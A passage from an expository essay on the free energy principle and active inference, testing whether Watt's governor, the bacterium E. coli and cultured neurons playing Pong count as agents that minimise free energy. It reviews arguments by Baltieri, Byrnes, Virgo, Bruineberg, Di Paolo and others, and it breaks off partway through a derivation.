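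Baltieri and colleagues call it a "category mistake" to look for the generative model inside the governor, because the noise terms and the large α are an observer's assumptions, not parts of the machine. They compare this to explaining the force between two electrons by saying that one electron calculates its distance from the other. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

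Their derivation builds on a more general result. A PID controller, which engineers use to hold many kinds of machinery at a set value, combines the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. According to the review *Predictive Coding* (2021), Baltieri and Buckley showed in 2019 that PID control is a special case of prediction error minimisation, in which the generative model is linear and tracks a quantity, its rate of change, and the rate of change of that rate. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) similarly obtains a controller that uses the present and accumulated errors by letting one rate constant in the model become infinite. *Predictive Coding* adds that the equivalence reveals hidden assumptions in PID control and suggests ways to extend it, which is a practical benefit if the extensions work.

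### What the second description predicts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the brain and AI safety, argues that feedback controllers are easier to understand in terms of feedback than in terms of active inference. His example is a thermostat in which a metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater. In active inference terms, the system "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the coil sticks a little, if the heater can start only once an hour, or if two thermostats share one heater. He bets that people who think about feedback will answer these questions much more easily than people who think about inference.

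If one of the two thermostats is set to 18°C and the other to 21°C, the room's temperature depends on how they are wired to the heater. If the heater runs only when both call for heat, it stops once the room passes 18°C, so the room stays near 18°C. If either one is enough, the room stays near 21°C. With the first wiring, the thermostat set to 21°C keeps "predicting" a temperature the room never reaches. A modeller can get the right answer by adding the wiring to the generative model, but will already have worked it out by ordinary reasoning about the wiring.

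The governor gives a harder test. Some governors hunt, meaning that the engine's speed swings up and down and never settles. The full mechanical equations, simplified for small disturbances, show that the speed settles only if

bI/m > 2G/ω₀

where b is the friction on the arms, m is the mass of a ball and ω₀ is the steady speed. Fitting heavier balls or a lighter flywheel can therefore make a steady engine hunt. The active inference equation contains neither b nor m, because Baltieri and colleagues assume that the arms are at rest and rederive only the equation for the engine. To predict hunting from their version, someone would have to put the mechanics of the arms back in.

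So the mechanical description predicts something that the inference description, as written, does not. The inference description makes an extra prediction of its own only if we add a claim about mechanism. In the model, the strength of the correction depends on π_z, the supposed reliability of the observed angle. A system that actually estimated this reliability would correct less strongly when its readings became noisier. Shaking the arms at random would not weaken the correction in a governor near equilibrium, because its response depends on the steam, the load and the flywheel. The extra prediction is therefore false of the governor, though it could be true of an animal.

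*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) proposes much the same test and distinguishes "being" a model from "having" one. A governor can be a model of its environment to an outside observer. But the hypothesis that a system has a model is warranted when it leads to new, testable predictions, and by this standard the governor does not have one.

Leventov answers Byrnes point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. On thermostats, he asks whether control theory becomes very incomplete for systems that are grown or trained rather than designed part by part, such as brains and large neural networks. He wants a general framework that would apply to any future AI system, whatever its architecture. He concedes that the active inference description of a plain thermostat is unhelpful but denies that it is incorrect. He sees it as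 a more general mathematical description, in the way that every group in algebra is also a semigroup.

That concedes Byrnes's point about thermostats, but the governor example can't settle whether the general description helps with a brain, for which nobody has a wiring diagram. Still, generality alone is a weak argument for the description. Someone studying an unknown controller wants to know which of many possible mechanisms it has, and a description that fits all of them won't help them choose.

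Byrnes and Leventov also disagree about the word "prediction". Byrnes thinks the free energy literature blurs the difference between a thermostat's implicit prediction and a weather computer's explicit forecasts. Leventov objects that Byrnes never defines the two terms. One way to separate them is to define a forecaster as a system that revises an explicit prediction when the evidence goes against it. In the limit that Baltieri and colleagues use, the governor would not count as a forecaster, because its μ stays at ψ₀ whatever the arms do, and only the engine changes.

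### When an interpretation is consistent

Choosing constants was enough to call μ a belief. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) sets a stricter condition. It starts with a "machine", which has internal states, inputs, and a rule that gives the probabilities of its next state. An interpretation adds a model of some hidden world and a map from each internal state to a belief about that world. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change by Bayes' rule whenever the machine changes state.

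In the simplest case, the machine is deterministic and the hidden fact h never changes. Write B(h | y) for the belief that the map assigns to state y. If input s takes the machine from y to y′, the condition is

B(h | y′) = p(s | h) B(h | y) / Σ p(s | h′) B(h′ | y)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. It has to hold for every state and for every input that the model treats as possible.

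One of their examples is a counter that receives two kinds of input, say heads and tails, and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the inputs. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If the count is 1, the belief in the first coin is 0.8. Another head should raise it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, which is the belief this interpretation assigns to a count of 2. But the same counter can be interpreted equally well using coins with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

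| Heads minus tails | Belief in the 0.8 coin, against 0.2 | Belief in the 0.9 coin, against 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Both columns obey Bayes' rule at every step, so one system can satisfy several interpretations. Infinitely many other pairs of coins would also work. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the machine's dynamics determine whether an interpretation is consistent, but not which of the consistent ones is correct. They leave open the possibility that this depends on something outside the machine, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for.

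The condition excludes a great deal. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, with only one hypothesis and nothing to learn, and many machines have no other. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some transitions between states are impossible. All the states that can follow a given state after a given input must encode the same posterior, so if noise can take the machine from any state to any other, all its states encode the same belief.

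This means that a version of the three beads with finitely many positions would have only the trivial interpretation, because thermal noise can carry a bead from any position to any other. The free energy account avoided this problem by averaging over the noise, whereas Virgo and colleagues require consistency from one moment to the next. They say it is not yet clear whether the free energy principle can be restated as a condition of this kind. They suggest that similar conditions should exist for approximate inference, and a fair comparison would need them.

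Their condition also does not depend on the machine's real surroundings. If no coin exists and a child is pressing the counter's buttons, the counter still has a consistent interpretation, but the beliefs attributed to it are wrong. By contrast, the physical derivation of the free energy principle takes its model from the true dynamics of system and environment. Separating the model from the true dynamics seems an improvement, because an account of beliefs needs to allow for false ones.

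The governor's belief does poorly by this standard. Its μ stays at ψ₀ whatever the arms do, so no observation can change the belief. This is close to the trivial interpretation.

### Adding goals and actions

A Bayesian reasoner of this kind has no goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals using partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In a POMDP, a hidden state changes over time, the decision-maker receives only partial information about it, and each action brings a reward that may depend on the state. A system counts as solving a POMDP if we can consistently interpret its states as beliefs, and if its actions are the best ones given those beliefs.

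Biehl and Virgo's systems are machines whose output depends only on their internal state. A governor roughly fits this form if time is divided into steps: the engine's speed is the input, the angle and motion of the arms are the internal state, and the valve opening is the output. The hidden state and rewards of the decision problem are part of the interpretation and need no physical counterpart. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the system and the decision problem together an "agent".

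Biehl and Virgo took their idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett but changed his test. Dennett's intentional stance means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. As Biehl and Virgo present it, this strategy is justified if it predicts better than working from the physical parts. They assume that the physics is already known and ask only whether beliefs and goals fit it consistently.

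The change makes the question precise, but it also makes it easier for a machine to count as an agent. A decision problem can reward every action equally, which makes anything a machine does optimal. Combined with the trivial belief, this makes any machine an agent relative to some problem, unless someone rules such problems out. Dennett's test would exclude these cases, because the trivial problem doesn't help us predict what the machine will do. Biehl and Virgo offer their definition only as an example of what an answer could look like, and they restrict it to exact Bayesian updating.

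McGregor and colleagues have since turned from internal states to behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) attribute goals and beliefs to processes with inputs and outputs, and the later paper uses only what an outsider can observe. This is closer to how people apply the intentional stance in everyday life, since they rarely know a system's internal workings. It also means that Watt's governor and the computational one van Gelder contrasted with it would receive the same interpretations if they moved the valve in the same way.

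### Map and territory

The philosophers Mel Andrews and Thomas van Es make a broader objection, often called the map and territory charge. They argue that writers on free energy treat features of their own model (the map), such as inference, as features of the system it describes (the territory). Baltieri and colleagues similarly complain of an "almost deliberate conflation" of claims about how minds are with claims about how best to describe them.

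Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the charge is itself a fallacy. They distinguish the scientist's model, which is a probability distribution over all the states of a system and its surroundings, from the system's internal states, which track what is outside it and so behave like a model. On this account, the scientist is mapping things that themselves act like maps, and those things again only behave as if they were making inferences.

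In their second argument, Ramstead and colleagues argue that modelling by free energy is mathematically equivalent to modelling by the principle of maximum entropy, which chooses the probability distribution that assumes least beyond the known constraints. They infer that the free energy model is the best one available given what the scientist knows, and that it therefore limits what any model of a physical process could be. On this view, the model (the map) is not always separate from the process it describes (the territory).

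The governor shows what the first argument gets right. Once the engine has settled, the angle of the arms corresponds to one engine speed, whether or not anyone is looking. If "estimating" means only this kind of tracking, the arms estimate the speed. But this does not mean that the machine contains z, w, α or a preference for ψ₀. Ramstead and colleagues also call it "mathematically indisputable" that systems which estimate statistics hold probabilistic beliefs. This is true on their definition of a belief, but most readers will take "belief" to mean more.

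The argument from maximum entropy is weaker. It assumes that the thing itself models its surroundings optimally, which is a large part of what the critics doubt. Ramstead and colleagues also say that the results of any real application depend mostly on the choice of generative model, so for the governor, an engineer has to supply the mechanics first. In their later restatement, they defend a more modest conclusion, that using the principle does not necessarily confuse map with territory, though someone could still do so. That seems correct, and Baltieri and colleagues could still be right about how people often write.

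Both sides agree that no experiment could refute the free energy principle. Ramstead and colleagues compare trying to refute it to trying to falsify calculus, and say that only particular models built with the principle can be wrong. Byrnes accepts this and asks whether the mathematics is worth the trouble. Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries, passes his test because physicists who avoid it end up proving much the same thing. By contrast, an engineer can design a good governor without ever encountering free energy.

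### Whether the governor is an agent

On the descriptive reading, the governor and the engine are both agents in the sense that an observer can model them as agents. For Biehl and Virgo, the question of whether the governor is an agent is incomplete until someone names the decision problem. The textbook *Active Inference* has a stricter definition, which requires an agent to choose among plans. The governor has no plans to choose from, because its free energy depends only on the present angle and how that angle is changing. Leventov similarly argues that the free energy principle alone covers only beliefs about the present, and that active inference becomes a theory of agency by adding beliefs about the future.

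The prescriptive reading applies better to the governor than to the beads, because a governor can do its job badly. But the free energy that Baltieri and colleagues wrote down is a poor measure of how badly. When the mill owner's extra machinery slows the engine by 9%, the arms settle at their new ψ₀, the prediction error returns to zero and F returns to its minimum. This happens because the goal in the model moves with the load, even though the mill owner still wants the old speed.

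A modeller could repair this by fixing the preferred angle at the one that matches the desired speed. The error would then persist under the heavier load. Control engineers already remove such errors by adding an integral term, which makes the controller also respond to accumulated error. Whichever mathematics they use, somebody other than the governor first has to decide how fast the engine should run.

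## A bacterium: whether a living thing must minimise free energy

If any system must minimise free energy without an engineer or owner requiring it to, a living thing is the obvious candidate. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* starves if it fails to find food, whereas a governor that works badly harms the mill owner's interests and not its own.

### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* swims in nearly straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis* (2025) reports that in a uniform, watery medium a run lasts about 1 second on average and a tumble about 0.1 second. The cell moves towards food without steering, by comparing the concentration of a chemical with what it was a moment earlier and running for longer while it is heading the right way.

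That bias is enough to carry the cell towards food. Suppose it moves along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and each tumble is equally likely to leave it facing up or down the food gradient. If runs average 1.5 seconds uphill and 1 second downhill, an uphill run covers 30 micrometres and a downhill run 20. One run in each direction, plus two tumbles of 0.1 seconds each, takes 2.7 seconds and moves the cell 10 micrometres uphill, an average of nearly 4 micrometres a second.

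*I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* (2024) describes this in terms of free energy by treating the bacterium as a generative model. Its core priors cover the range of energy levels and chemical contents in which its metabolism works well. Evolution set these priors, and the genome encodes them. When the cell's body leaves this range, its sensory state counts as surprising. A tumble then gives the cell a chance of a better heading, although any single tumble may make things worse.

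So far, this is as-if inference. *Born to act* (2025) points out that the cell's receptors pass their signals directly to its molecular motor. A modeller can call that pathway a belief but doesn't have to. In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (2020), Tschantz and colleagues simulate a cell that does more. It learns how its movements change what it senses, and it uses expected free energy to choose actions. They compare this rule with seeking only preferred outcomes, seeking only information, and acting at random. They say the model is not meant as a realistic account of bacteria, so it is not evidence that a real *E. coli* weighs one plan against another.

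### From persisting to "must"

Bruineberg presents the free energy principle as a move from a description, that living systems survive for long periods, to a prescription, that a living system must minimise its free energy. Like the textbook's high road, the argument starts from a probability distribution over the states an organism can live in, so that staying alive means keeping surprisal low. Bruineberg adds that the organism's regulatory system has no access to this distribution and has to rely on an estimate. If the estimate is close enough to the real conditions for survival, lowering free energy keeps the organism within them. This requires action as well as perception, since a cold lizard has to move into the sun and perception alone can only make it more certain that it is cold.

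Bruineberg says that the prescriptive statement supplies necessary and sufficient conditions for survival. *E. coli* gives reasons to doubt both. Suppose an experimenter adds an indigestible chemical that binds to the cell's food receptors. The cell swims up the gradient, senses exactly what its priors make probable, and starves. Conversely, a mutant that cannot swim can live comfortably in a flask of stirred broth. Following the gradient of free energy helps an organism survive where the estimate is good, and evolution has usually made it good in the places where the organism's ancestors lived.

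The claim that a bacterium must minimise free energy is also ambiguous, because "must" has several meanings. The claim might be a mathematical consequence, in the way that the angles of a flat triangle must add up to 180°, without exception. It might be a condition for survival, in the way that a diver must breathe or die. Or it might be a standard, in the way that a witness must tell the truth, which applies even to a witness who lies and gets away with it.

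### A dying bacterium

A cell that is failing to stay alive can help separate these. Suppose a cell is either fed or starved in any given hour, and an observer follows three cells for 100 hours: one thriving, one starving, and one dead from the start. The observer can compute each cell's average surprisal using probabilities from that cell's own record, or can give "fed" a probability of 0.9 for every cell because *E. coli* needs food.

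| Cell | Hours fed, hours starved | Average surprisal by its own record (nats) | Average surprisal with "fed" set at 0.9 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving | 90, 10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Starving | 10, 90 | 0.33 | 2.08 |
| Dead | 0, 100 | 0 | 2.30 |

If surprisal is measured using the frequencies in each cell's own record, a starving cell does as well as a thriving one, and a dead cell does best of all. No other set of probabilities would give the record a lower average surprisal, so every cell reaches its minimum, whatever happens to it. Even a dying bacterium meets the requirement, so "must" has the same force here as it does for the triangle.

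If the probability of "fed" is set at 0.9, a starving cell has higher surprisal than a fed one. But the 0.9 came from knowing what *E. coli* lives on. The formula for surprisal would work equally well with 0.1, which would make the starving cell look healthy.

Both ways of finding the probabilities appear in the literature. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) quotes Friston's 2013 explanation that the average time a system spends in a state can be read as the probability of finding it there. The table's first column of results uses this method. Bruineberg's distribution covers both the states that an agent typically frequents and those it has to frequent. The two sets are much the same for a healthy animal, but they differ for a dying one, which typically frequents states that are killing it.

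Taking the probabilities from the species instead of the single cell avoids the problem only if the other cells are thriving. If most of the population is close to starvation, a starving cell is typical and a well-fed one is surprising. The observer therefore has to choose a healthy population first, which requires already knowing what counts as health.

The remaining sense of "must" is the diver's. To stay alive, the cell must keep its energy supply and its chemistry within certain limits. This is true, and the cell can fail to do it. Biologists find the limits by studying cells, and a free energy theorist then writes them into the model as probabilities. But a condition for survival is not a standard, because it does not settle whether the cell ought to survive.

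### Hohwy's norm and the crooked scientist

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy tried to find a standard within the system itself. In a passage from his 2013 book that Bruineberg discusses, he asks what fact about a person could make it true that she correctly follows the rule of minimising prediction error, the mismatch between what she predicts and what she senses. He rejects the answer that the rule leads to true representations, because truth and representation are among the things he wants the rule to explain, which would make the answer circular. He appeals instead to self-organisation. Someone who does not minimise prediction error fails to protect herself as well as possible from the disorder that will eventually destroy her. When Hohwy writes "I am my own existence proof", he means that a person's existing is the fact that she follows the rule, not her purpose in following it.

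On Hohwy's view, a bacterium follows the rule of minimising free energy just by maintaining itself, even though nobody sets it tasks and it has no concept of truth.

Bruineberg agrees that the norm has to rest on survival, but argues that this changes what an organism must do to meet it. He imagines standing under a shower that is too hot. That is the best explanation of what he feels, and any experiment would confirm it. A scientist would accept the hypothesis, but a person who wants to avoid burns has to treat it as extremely improbable and turn the tap until the evidence changes. Bruineberg calls such a person a "crooked scientist", committed to the theory "I am alive" and manipulating the world to keep it true. Under a norm that rests on survival, accurate beliefs therefore matter only so far as they help the organism stay viable.

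This reply is convincing against the view that perception and action aim mainly at truth, but it still allows a norm of viability, which Hohwy could accept. His existence proof is a bigger problem. If existing is the same as following the rule, then the rule isn't a standard, because nothing that exists can break it and a dead bacterium no longer exists.

Hohwy could answer that a living thing can follow the rule more or less well, since he speaks of protecting oneself "optimally". A sick bacterium would then be following it badly. But this answer needs a measure of how well a cell is doing, and there is more than one candidate. Some strains of *E. coli* carry genes that make a few cells burst and release a toxin, which kills competing bacteria but spares the burst cells' relatives. A cell that bursts does very badly if the measure is its own survival, but may do well if the measure is the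 spread of its genes. We can't tell which measure is right from the fact that the cell once existed.

### The dark room

An old objection is that an animal that minimises surprisal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen to it, yet animals don't do this. The equivalent for *E. coli* would be a drop of clean water at a constant temperature, where conditions never change.

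The standard answer is that surprisal depends on the model, and an animal's model gives a low probability to sitting hungry in the dark. If the cell's model gives "fed" a probability of 0.9, each starved hour in the drop has a surprisal of 2.30 nats and each fed hour anywhere else has 0.11, which makes the drop about the most surprising place the cell could be.

The answer depends on the model not adapting to the drop. Suppose the cell learned its probabilities from experience using Laplace's rule, which gives an outcome that has occurred n times out of n a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of occurring again. After 8 hours of starvation, the cell would give another such hour a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of 0.11. After 98 hours, the surprisal would be 0.01. The longer the cell starved, the lower the surprisal of starvation would be, and the less reason the cell would have to leave.

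Bruineberg concludes that an agent's priors must describe an optimal world, not the actual one. He quotes Friston's suggestion that one can "marinate an agent in the statistics of an optimal world". Friston says that teachers, parents and other members of the species create such worlds, and that in robotics someone has to show the robot how to perform the task. In *E. coli*, natural selection produced such priors by eliminating lineages whose responses led them away from food.

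So the dark room objection does not refute the free energy principle. But the answer to it depends on a model that already includes the animal's needs, and in each of these cases something other than free energy minimisation supplied them. Bruineberg himself thinks the literature has not yet explained well how agents learn such optimistic priors.

### Whether a living thing has a steady state

All this assumes that a bacterium has a steady state. Enactivists, who trace the mind to the activity by which living bodies maintain themselves, doubt that it does. Di Paolo and his colleagues start from autopoiesis. An autopoietic system continually produces the network of processes that produces it and, in doing so, separates itself from its surroundings. A crystal forming in a supersaturated solution organises itself and persists, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't keep regenerating the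 processes that formed it. The free energy derivation assumes a Markov blanket and an unchanging distribution. Di Paolo and his colleagues object that such a system need not produce its own boundary, and that nothing needs rebuilding once it reaches the steady state.

Their main argument concerns history. In their sense, a system has a history if its possibilities change, not only its state. New variables appear, old constraints disappear, and the laws that describe the system one day may not describe it the next. They give embryonic development, metamorphosis and habit formation as examples. They define adaptivity, a living thing's capacity to avoid courses that lead towards death, as involving such changes. An organism heading for trouble changes the dynamics that were taking it there. A steady state requires the dynamics to stay the same, so they conclude that adaptivity and the steady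 state contradict each other.

A defender can reply that the dynamics only seem to change because the theorist left something out. When *E. coli* runs out of glucose, it can switch on the genes for digesting lactose. If the theorist adds the position of that switch to the list of states, both diets can belong to one larger steady state. Di Paolo and colleagues consider this reply and mention that the philosopher Andy Clark proposed something similar for insects that undergo metamorphosis, in which the whole life cycle minimises free energy. They answer that this approach would make every activity statistically routine, and so could not cover someone who learns to drive or gives up an old interest.

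That answer is good for people but weaker for bacteria, because a bacterium's ancestors also used most of its switches. It is stronger when a cell gains the ability to survive a new drug by taking up a ring of DNA from a neighbour, because a list of the cell's earlier states might well not have included that ability.

The defender could instead claim only that an organism passes through a series of local steady states. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that this does not explain the transitions between those states, when nothing guarantees that the organism will minimise free energy. Because an organism's life often depends on these transitions, the objection weakens the claim that it must minimise free energy to survive. They don't claim to have proved that the two theories can never fit together.

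Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that stability doesn't distinguish agents, because pendulums are stable too. She compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the network at a constant 400 kilovolts. The centre forecasts demand and calls on reserves before it needs them. It also depends on its own success in a weak sense, because its backup generators would eventually stop in a long blackout. But its transistors and copper wires would remain, and it could restart when the power returned. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane are unstable, so its metabolism has to keep repairing and replacing them. If its supply of matter and energy stops, its structure breaks down.

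Nave overstates this a little when she says that the breakdown is irreparable, since microbiologists keep *E. coli* in freezers for years with its metabolism stopped and then revive it. Her contrast still holds at temperatures where the cell is active, and it gives a basis for calling something a failure, which the steady state did not. A cell that stops feeding itself loses the parts it needs to feed itself. The control centre, by contrast, does not rebuild its transistors, and people care about 400 kilovolts because they want to use the electricity.

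### An attempt to reconcile the two views

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, try to keep both theories. They accept that the free energy principle covers pendulums and governors, but only as "mere" active inference. Living things, they say, perform "adaptive" active inference, choosing actions that lower expected free energy. Their example is a program by Tschantz and colleagues, in which a simulated cell tumbles when it estimates that running has less value, learns what tumbling does, and then goes back to running. Kiverstein and colleagues say the cell managed at least some gradient climbing, and they treat changes in its free energy as feedback on how well it is doing.

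Their reply to Di Paolo and colleagues relies on metastability. The parts of a metastable system tend both to coordinate and to act independently, so the system keeps moving from one pattern to another without an outside push. They argue that an agent would need dynamics like this to balance exploring with pursuing its goals. Exploration may raise free energy for a while, which gives the agent room to reorganise itself.

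This explains why a system keeps changing, but does not fully account for its history. A system can move forever among a fixed set of patterns, and Di Paolo and colleagues were asking how the set itself changes. Kiverstein and colleagues also reply that models based on the free energy principle are idealisations. A living system can break a model's assumptions for a time and still conform to them on average and in the long run. This is a reasonable defence of a model, but it is less useful for showing what organisms must do, because a bacterium is not required to match an idealisation.

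They admit that nobody has yet built the formal models they have in mind. They also acknowledge the objection that a simulated bacterium might model autonomy without having any, since the program exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings and does not produce itself.

### Models that reach into the future

Another way to narrow the principle is to ask how far ahead a system's model extends. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, call this temporal depth and use it to distinguish kinds of goal-directedness. Some systems minimise free energy only in the moment. Others also model what would happen if they took different actions, so they can minimise expected free energy too. Beni and Friston write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". A goal in this sense is an intended future state, which may never come about.

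Beni and Friston start from the biologist Ernst Mayr's view that an individual acts purposefully if it carries a program, as a migrating bird does, while a historical process such as evolution cannot. *E. coli*, with its inherited responses to food, would seem to pass Mayr's test but fails theirs, since they name a single cell, along with natural selection, as something that may lack advanced agency. *Born to act* similarly describes bacteria's active inference as "merely reflexive" because they cannot defer an action, and contrasts it with planning that uses a model of future consequences. The cell compares current concentrations with those of the recent past, but does not predict future ones.

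Defenders of the free energy principle therefore disagree about the bacterium. Kiverstein and colleagues use gradient climbing as their example of living things choosing among options, while Beni and Friston use the single cell as an example of something that cannot. Much of the disagreement comes from the simulation, which evaluates future actions even though the real cell, as far as anyone knows, does not.

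Temporal depth is a better criterion than minimising free energy, because it excludes pendulums and thermostats and allows an agent to miss its goals. It also classifies the cases quite differently from Nave's criterion.

| | Pendulum | Grid control centre | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a stable state after a disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts on forecasts | No | Yes | Not that anyone has shown for its swimming |
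| Rebuilds the parts it acts with | No | No | Yes |

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, take a requirement from each of the last two rows. They argue that persistence and steady-state descriptions are too permissive to define agency, since a flame or a hurricane would qualify. They distinguish autonomy, in which a system regenerates the constraints that make it what it is, from goal-directedness, in which it tends to maintain the conditions for its own survival. On their account, agency requires an organism to adjust how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures, and this anticipation must come from its own organisation. They use active inference as a modelling tool within this theory, not to define an agent. On these definitions, *E. coli* looks autonomous and goal-directed. Whether it is an agent depends on whether its longer runs up a gradient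 count as anticipating food or only as responding to what it sensed in the last second or so.

### Whether the bacterium is an agent

On the descriptive reading, an observer can model *E. coli* as minimising free energy, at least over periods when its dynamics stay roughly the same. Unlike the beads, the bacterium also meets the looser definition of an agent in *Active Inference*, because it is an adaptive system that samples its surroundings. It fails the stricter definition, which requires a choice among plans, although the simulation of it by Tschantz and colleagues meets that definition.

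On the prescriptive reading, the bacterium can do badly in a way that affects its own survival, and no one outside it has to set the standard. If Nave is right, the standard comes from the cell's dependence on its own activity. Free energy can express that standard once someone has written the cell's needs into the model, but a cell can still lower its free energy without meeting the standard, as it does when it swims towards a chemical it cannot digest and starves.

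## Cultured neurons: testing the description in living tissue

Neurons grown in a dish allow a more direct test than a simulated bacterium, because experimenters control what the cells receive and can record how they respond. Two teams have used such cultures to test predictions drawn from the free energy principle. One connected the cells to a video game, and the other gave them mixed signals to separate. Friston co-wrote both papers.

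### Neurons connected to Pong

For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew 800,000 to a million cortical cells on each electrode chip. Some cells came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. The team named the system DishBrain and connected it to a version of Pong, the arcade game in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball.

Eight electrodes stimulated each culture in a pattern that depended on where the ball was. The software moved the paddle up or down according to the activity in two other areas of the culture. If the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered regular pulses at 100 a second for a tenth of a second. If it missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

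Kagan and colleagues predicted that the cultures would change their activity to avoid unpredictable stimulation, and therefore play better. They compared the average rally length in the first 5 minutes of a session with the average in the last 15.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | Yes, t = 6.15 |
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | Yes, t = 10.44 |
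| Neurons with no information about the ball (20 cultures) | 42 | No |
| Chips with growth medium but no cells (6 chips) | 80 | No |
| Random noise in a simulated game (3 random seeds) | 38 | No |

Dividing each t value by the square root of the number of sessions gives a rough effect size. The average improvement was about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the change for mouse neurons and 0.9 times for human ones, which is fairly large.

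But the sessions were not independent, because each culture played many times. The p value that Kagan and colleagues report for human neurons matches a paired test that treats all 138 sessions as independent. In the worst case, repeated sessions with the same culture would add no information. The t value would then fall to about 2.9 for human neurons, which is still significant by the usual standard, and to about 1.8 for mouse neurons, which isn't. The right values are probably between these and the ones obtained by treating every session as independent.

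In the first 5 minutes, the human neurons played worse than the mouse neurons, the chips without cells and the random noise, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. But in the last 15 minutes, both kinds of neuron had longer rallies than all three controls. Extra paddle movement doesn't explain the longer rallies, since the noise-driven paddle moved most and played no better than the other controls.

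### What the cultures learned from

A follow-up experiment of 486 sessions varied the feedback. Some cultures had the same feedback as before. For others, a miss led to a period of silence and then a random restart. A third set had no feedback on misses, so the ball bounced and play continued, though the cultures still received its position. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly during a session (t = 7.48). Those given silence still ended up playing better than those with no feedback.

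This shows that information about the ball was not enough, and that the consequences of a miss mattered. It doesn't show that predictability was what mattered, because a hit produced 10 pulses in a tenth of a second on every electrode, whereas a miss produced about 20 pulses spread over four seconds. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the fast pulses may have stabilised the connections between neurons and the unpredictable stimulation may have disrupted them. They offer this as a way for a culture to lower free energy, but it would explain the result just as well without free energy. A better test would use the same number of pulses, at the same rate and on the same electrodes, after hits and misses, and vary only whether the pattern was predictable.

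The silent condition raises the dark room objection again. Four seconds of silence are easier to predict than a game of Pong, so we might expect a culture that avoided surprisal from moment to moment to miss the ball. Kagan and colleagues answer that the ball then restarts in a random direction, which makes missing less predictable overall. That may be right, but it depends on how far ahead the culture's supposed model predicts, which nobody has measured.

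Kagan and colleagues also predicted what would happen inside the cultures, using the entropy of the neurons' responses (how varied they were) as a stand-in for average surprisal. As they expected, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable stimulation. However, it rose even higher after silence, from which the cultures learned less. The researchers call these results supportive but not conclusive, and say that future work should use a generative model. The lack of one is a serious gap, because free energy can't be calculated without it.

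A later study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs. It uses the same system and the same two sources of cells as the original work, so it extends that work but does not independently replicate it.

### The claim of sentience

Kagan and colleagues called the cultures sentient, which they defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A phone that learns how bright its owner likes the screen in different light arguably meets that definition. Most people use "sentient" to mean able to feel, and the experiment provides no evidence about whether the cultures can feel.

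Other writers took up the stronger meaning. *Playing Brains* discusses the ethical challenges of "silicon sentience", and *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* examines whether such a network has phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. These questions arise from growing networks of human neurons, so they would deserve attention however well the cultures had played Pong.

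Friston, Kagan, Isomura and others later divided behaviour more finely in *Active inference and intentional behaviour*. Reactive behaviour responds to the present situation. Sentient behaviour, in their sense, depends on a model of the consequences of the agent's actions. In intentional behaviour, the agent also aims for a particular end state and plans backwards from it. They simulated the Pong experiment to illustrate the differences.

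"Sentient" now has a stricter definition than it did in the 2022 paper, and the Pong results don't settle whether the cultures meet it. A culture could improve because stimulation strengthened some connections and weakened others, with no model of consequences. Psychologists test for such a model in rats by training a rat to press a lever for food, making the food unpleasant in a separate setting, and then checking whether the rat presses less as soon as it returns to the lever. Experimenters could try something similar with a culture by pairing the pulses that follow a hit with unpredictable stimulation outside the game. If the culture acted on a model of consequences, it should then stop trying to hit the ball as soon as play resumed.

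### How a neuron's equation becomes free energy

The second experiment used a mathematical result that supplies the missing generative model. Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) showed in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* that a certain class of neural networks can be rewritten as minimising variational free energy. A single neuron illustrates the main step.

Let x be the neuron's activity, between 0 and 1, and let o be an input that is either 1 or 0. The connection has strength W, and h sets how readily the neuron fires. In a standard simplified model,

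dx/dt ∝ −ln[x/(1 − x)] + Wo + h

Integrating the right-hand side and reversing its sign gives a cost that the neuron's activity always lowers:

L = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − x(Wo + h)

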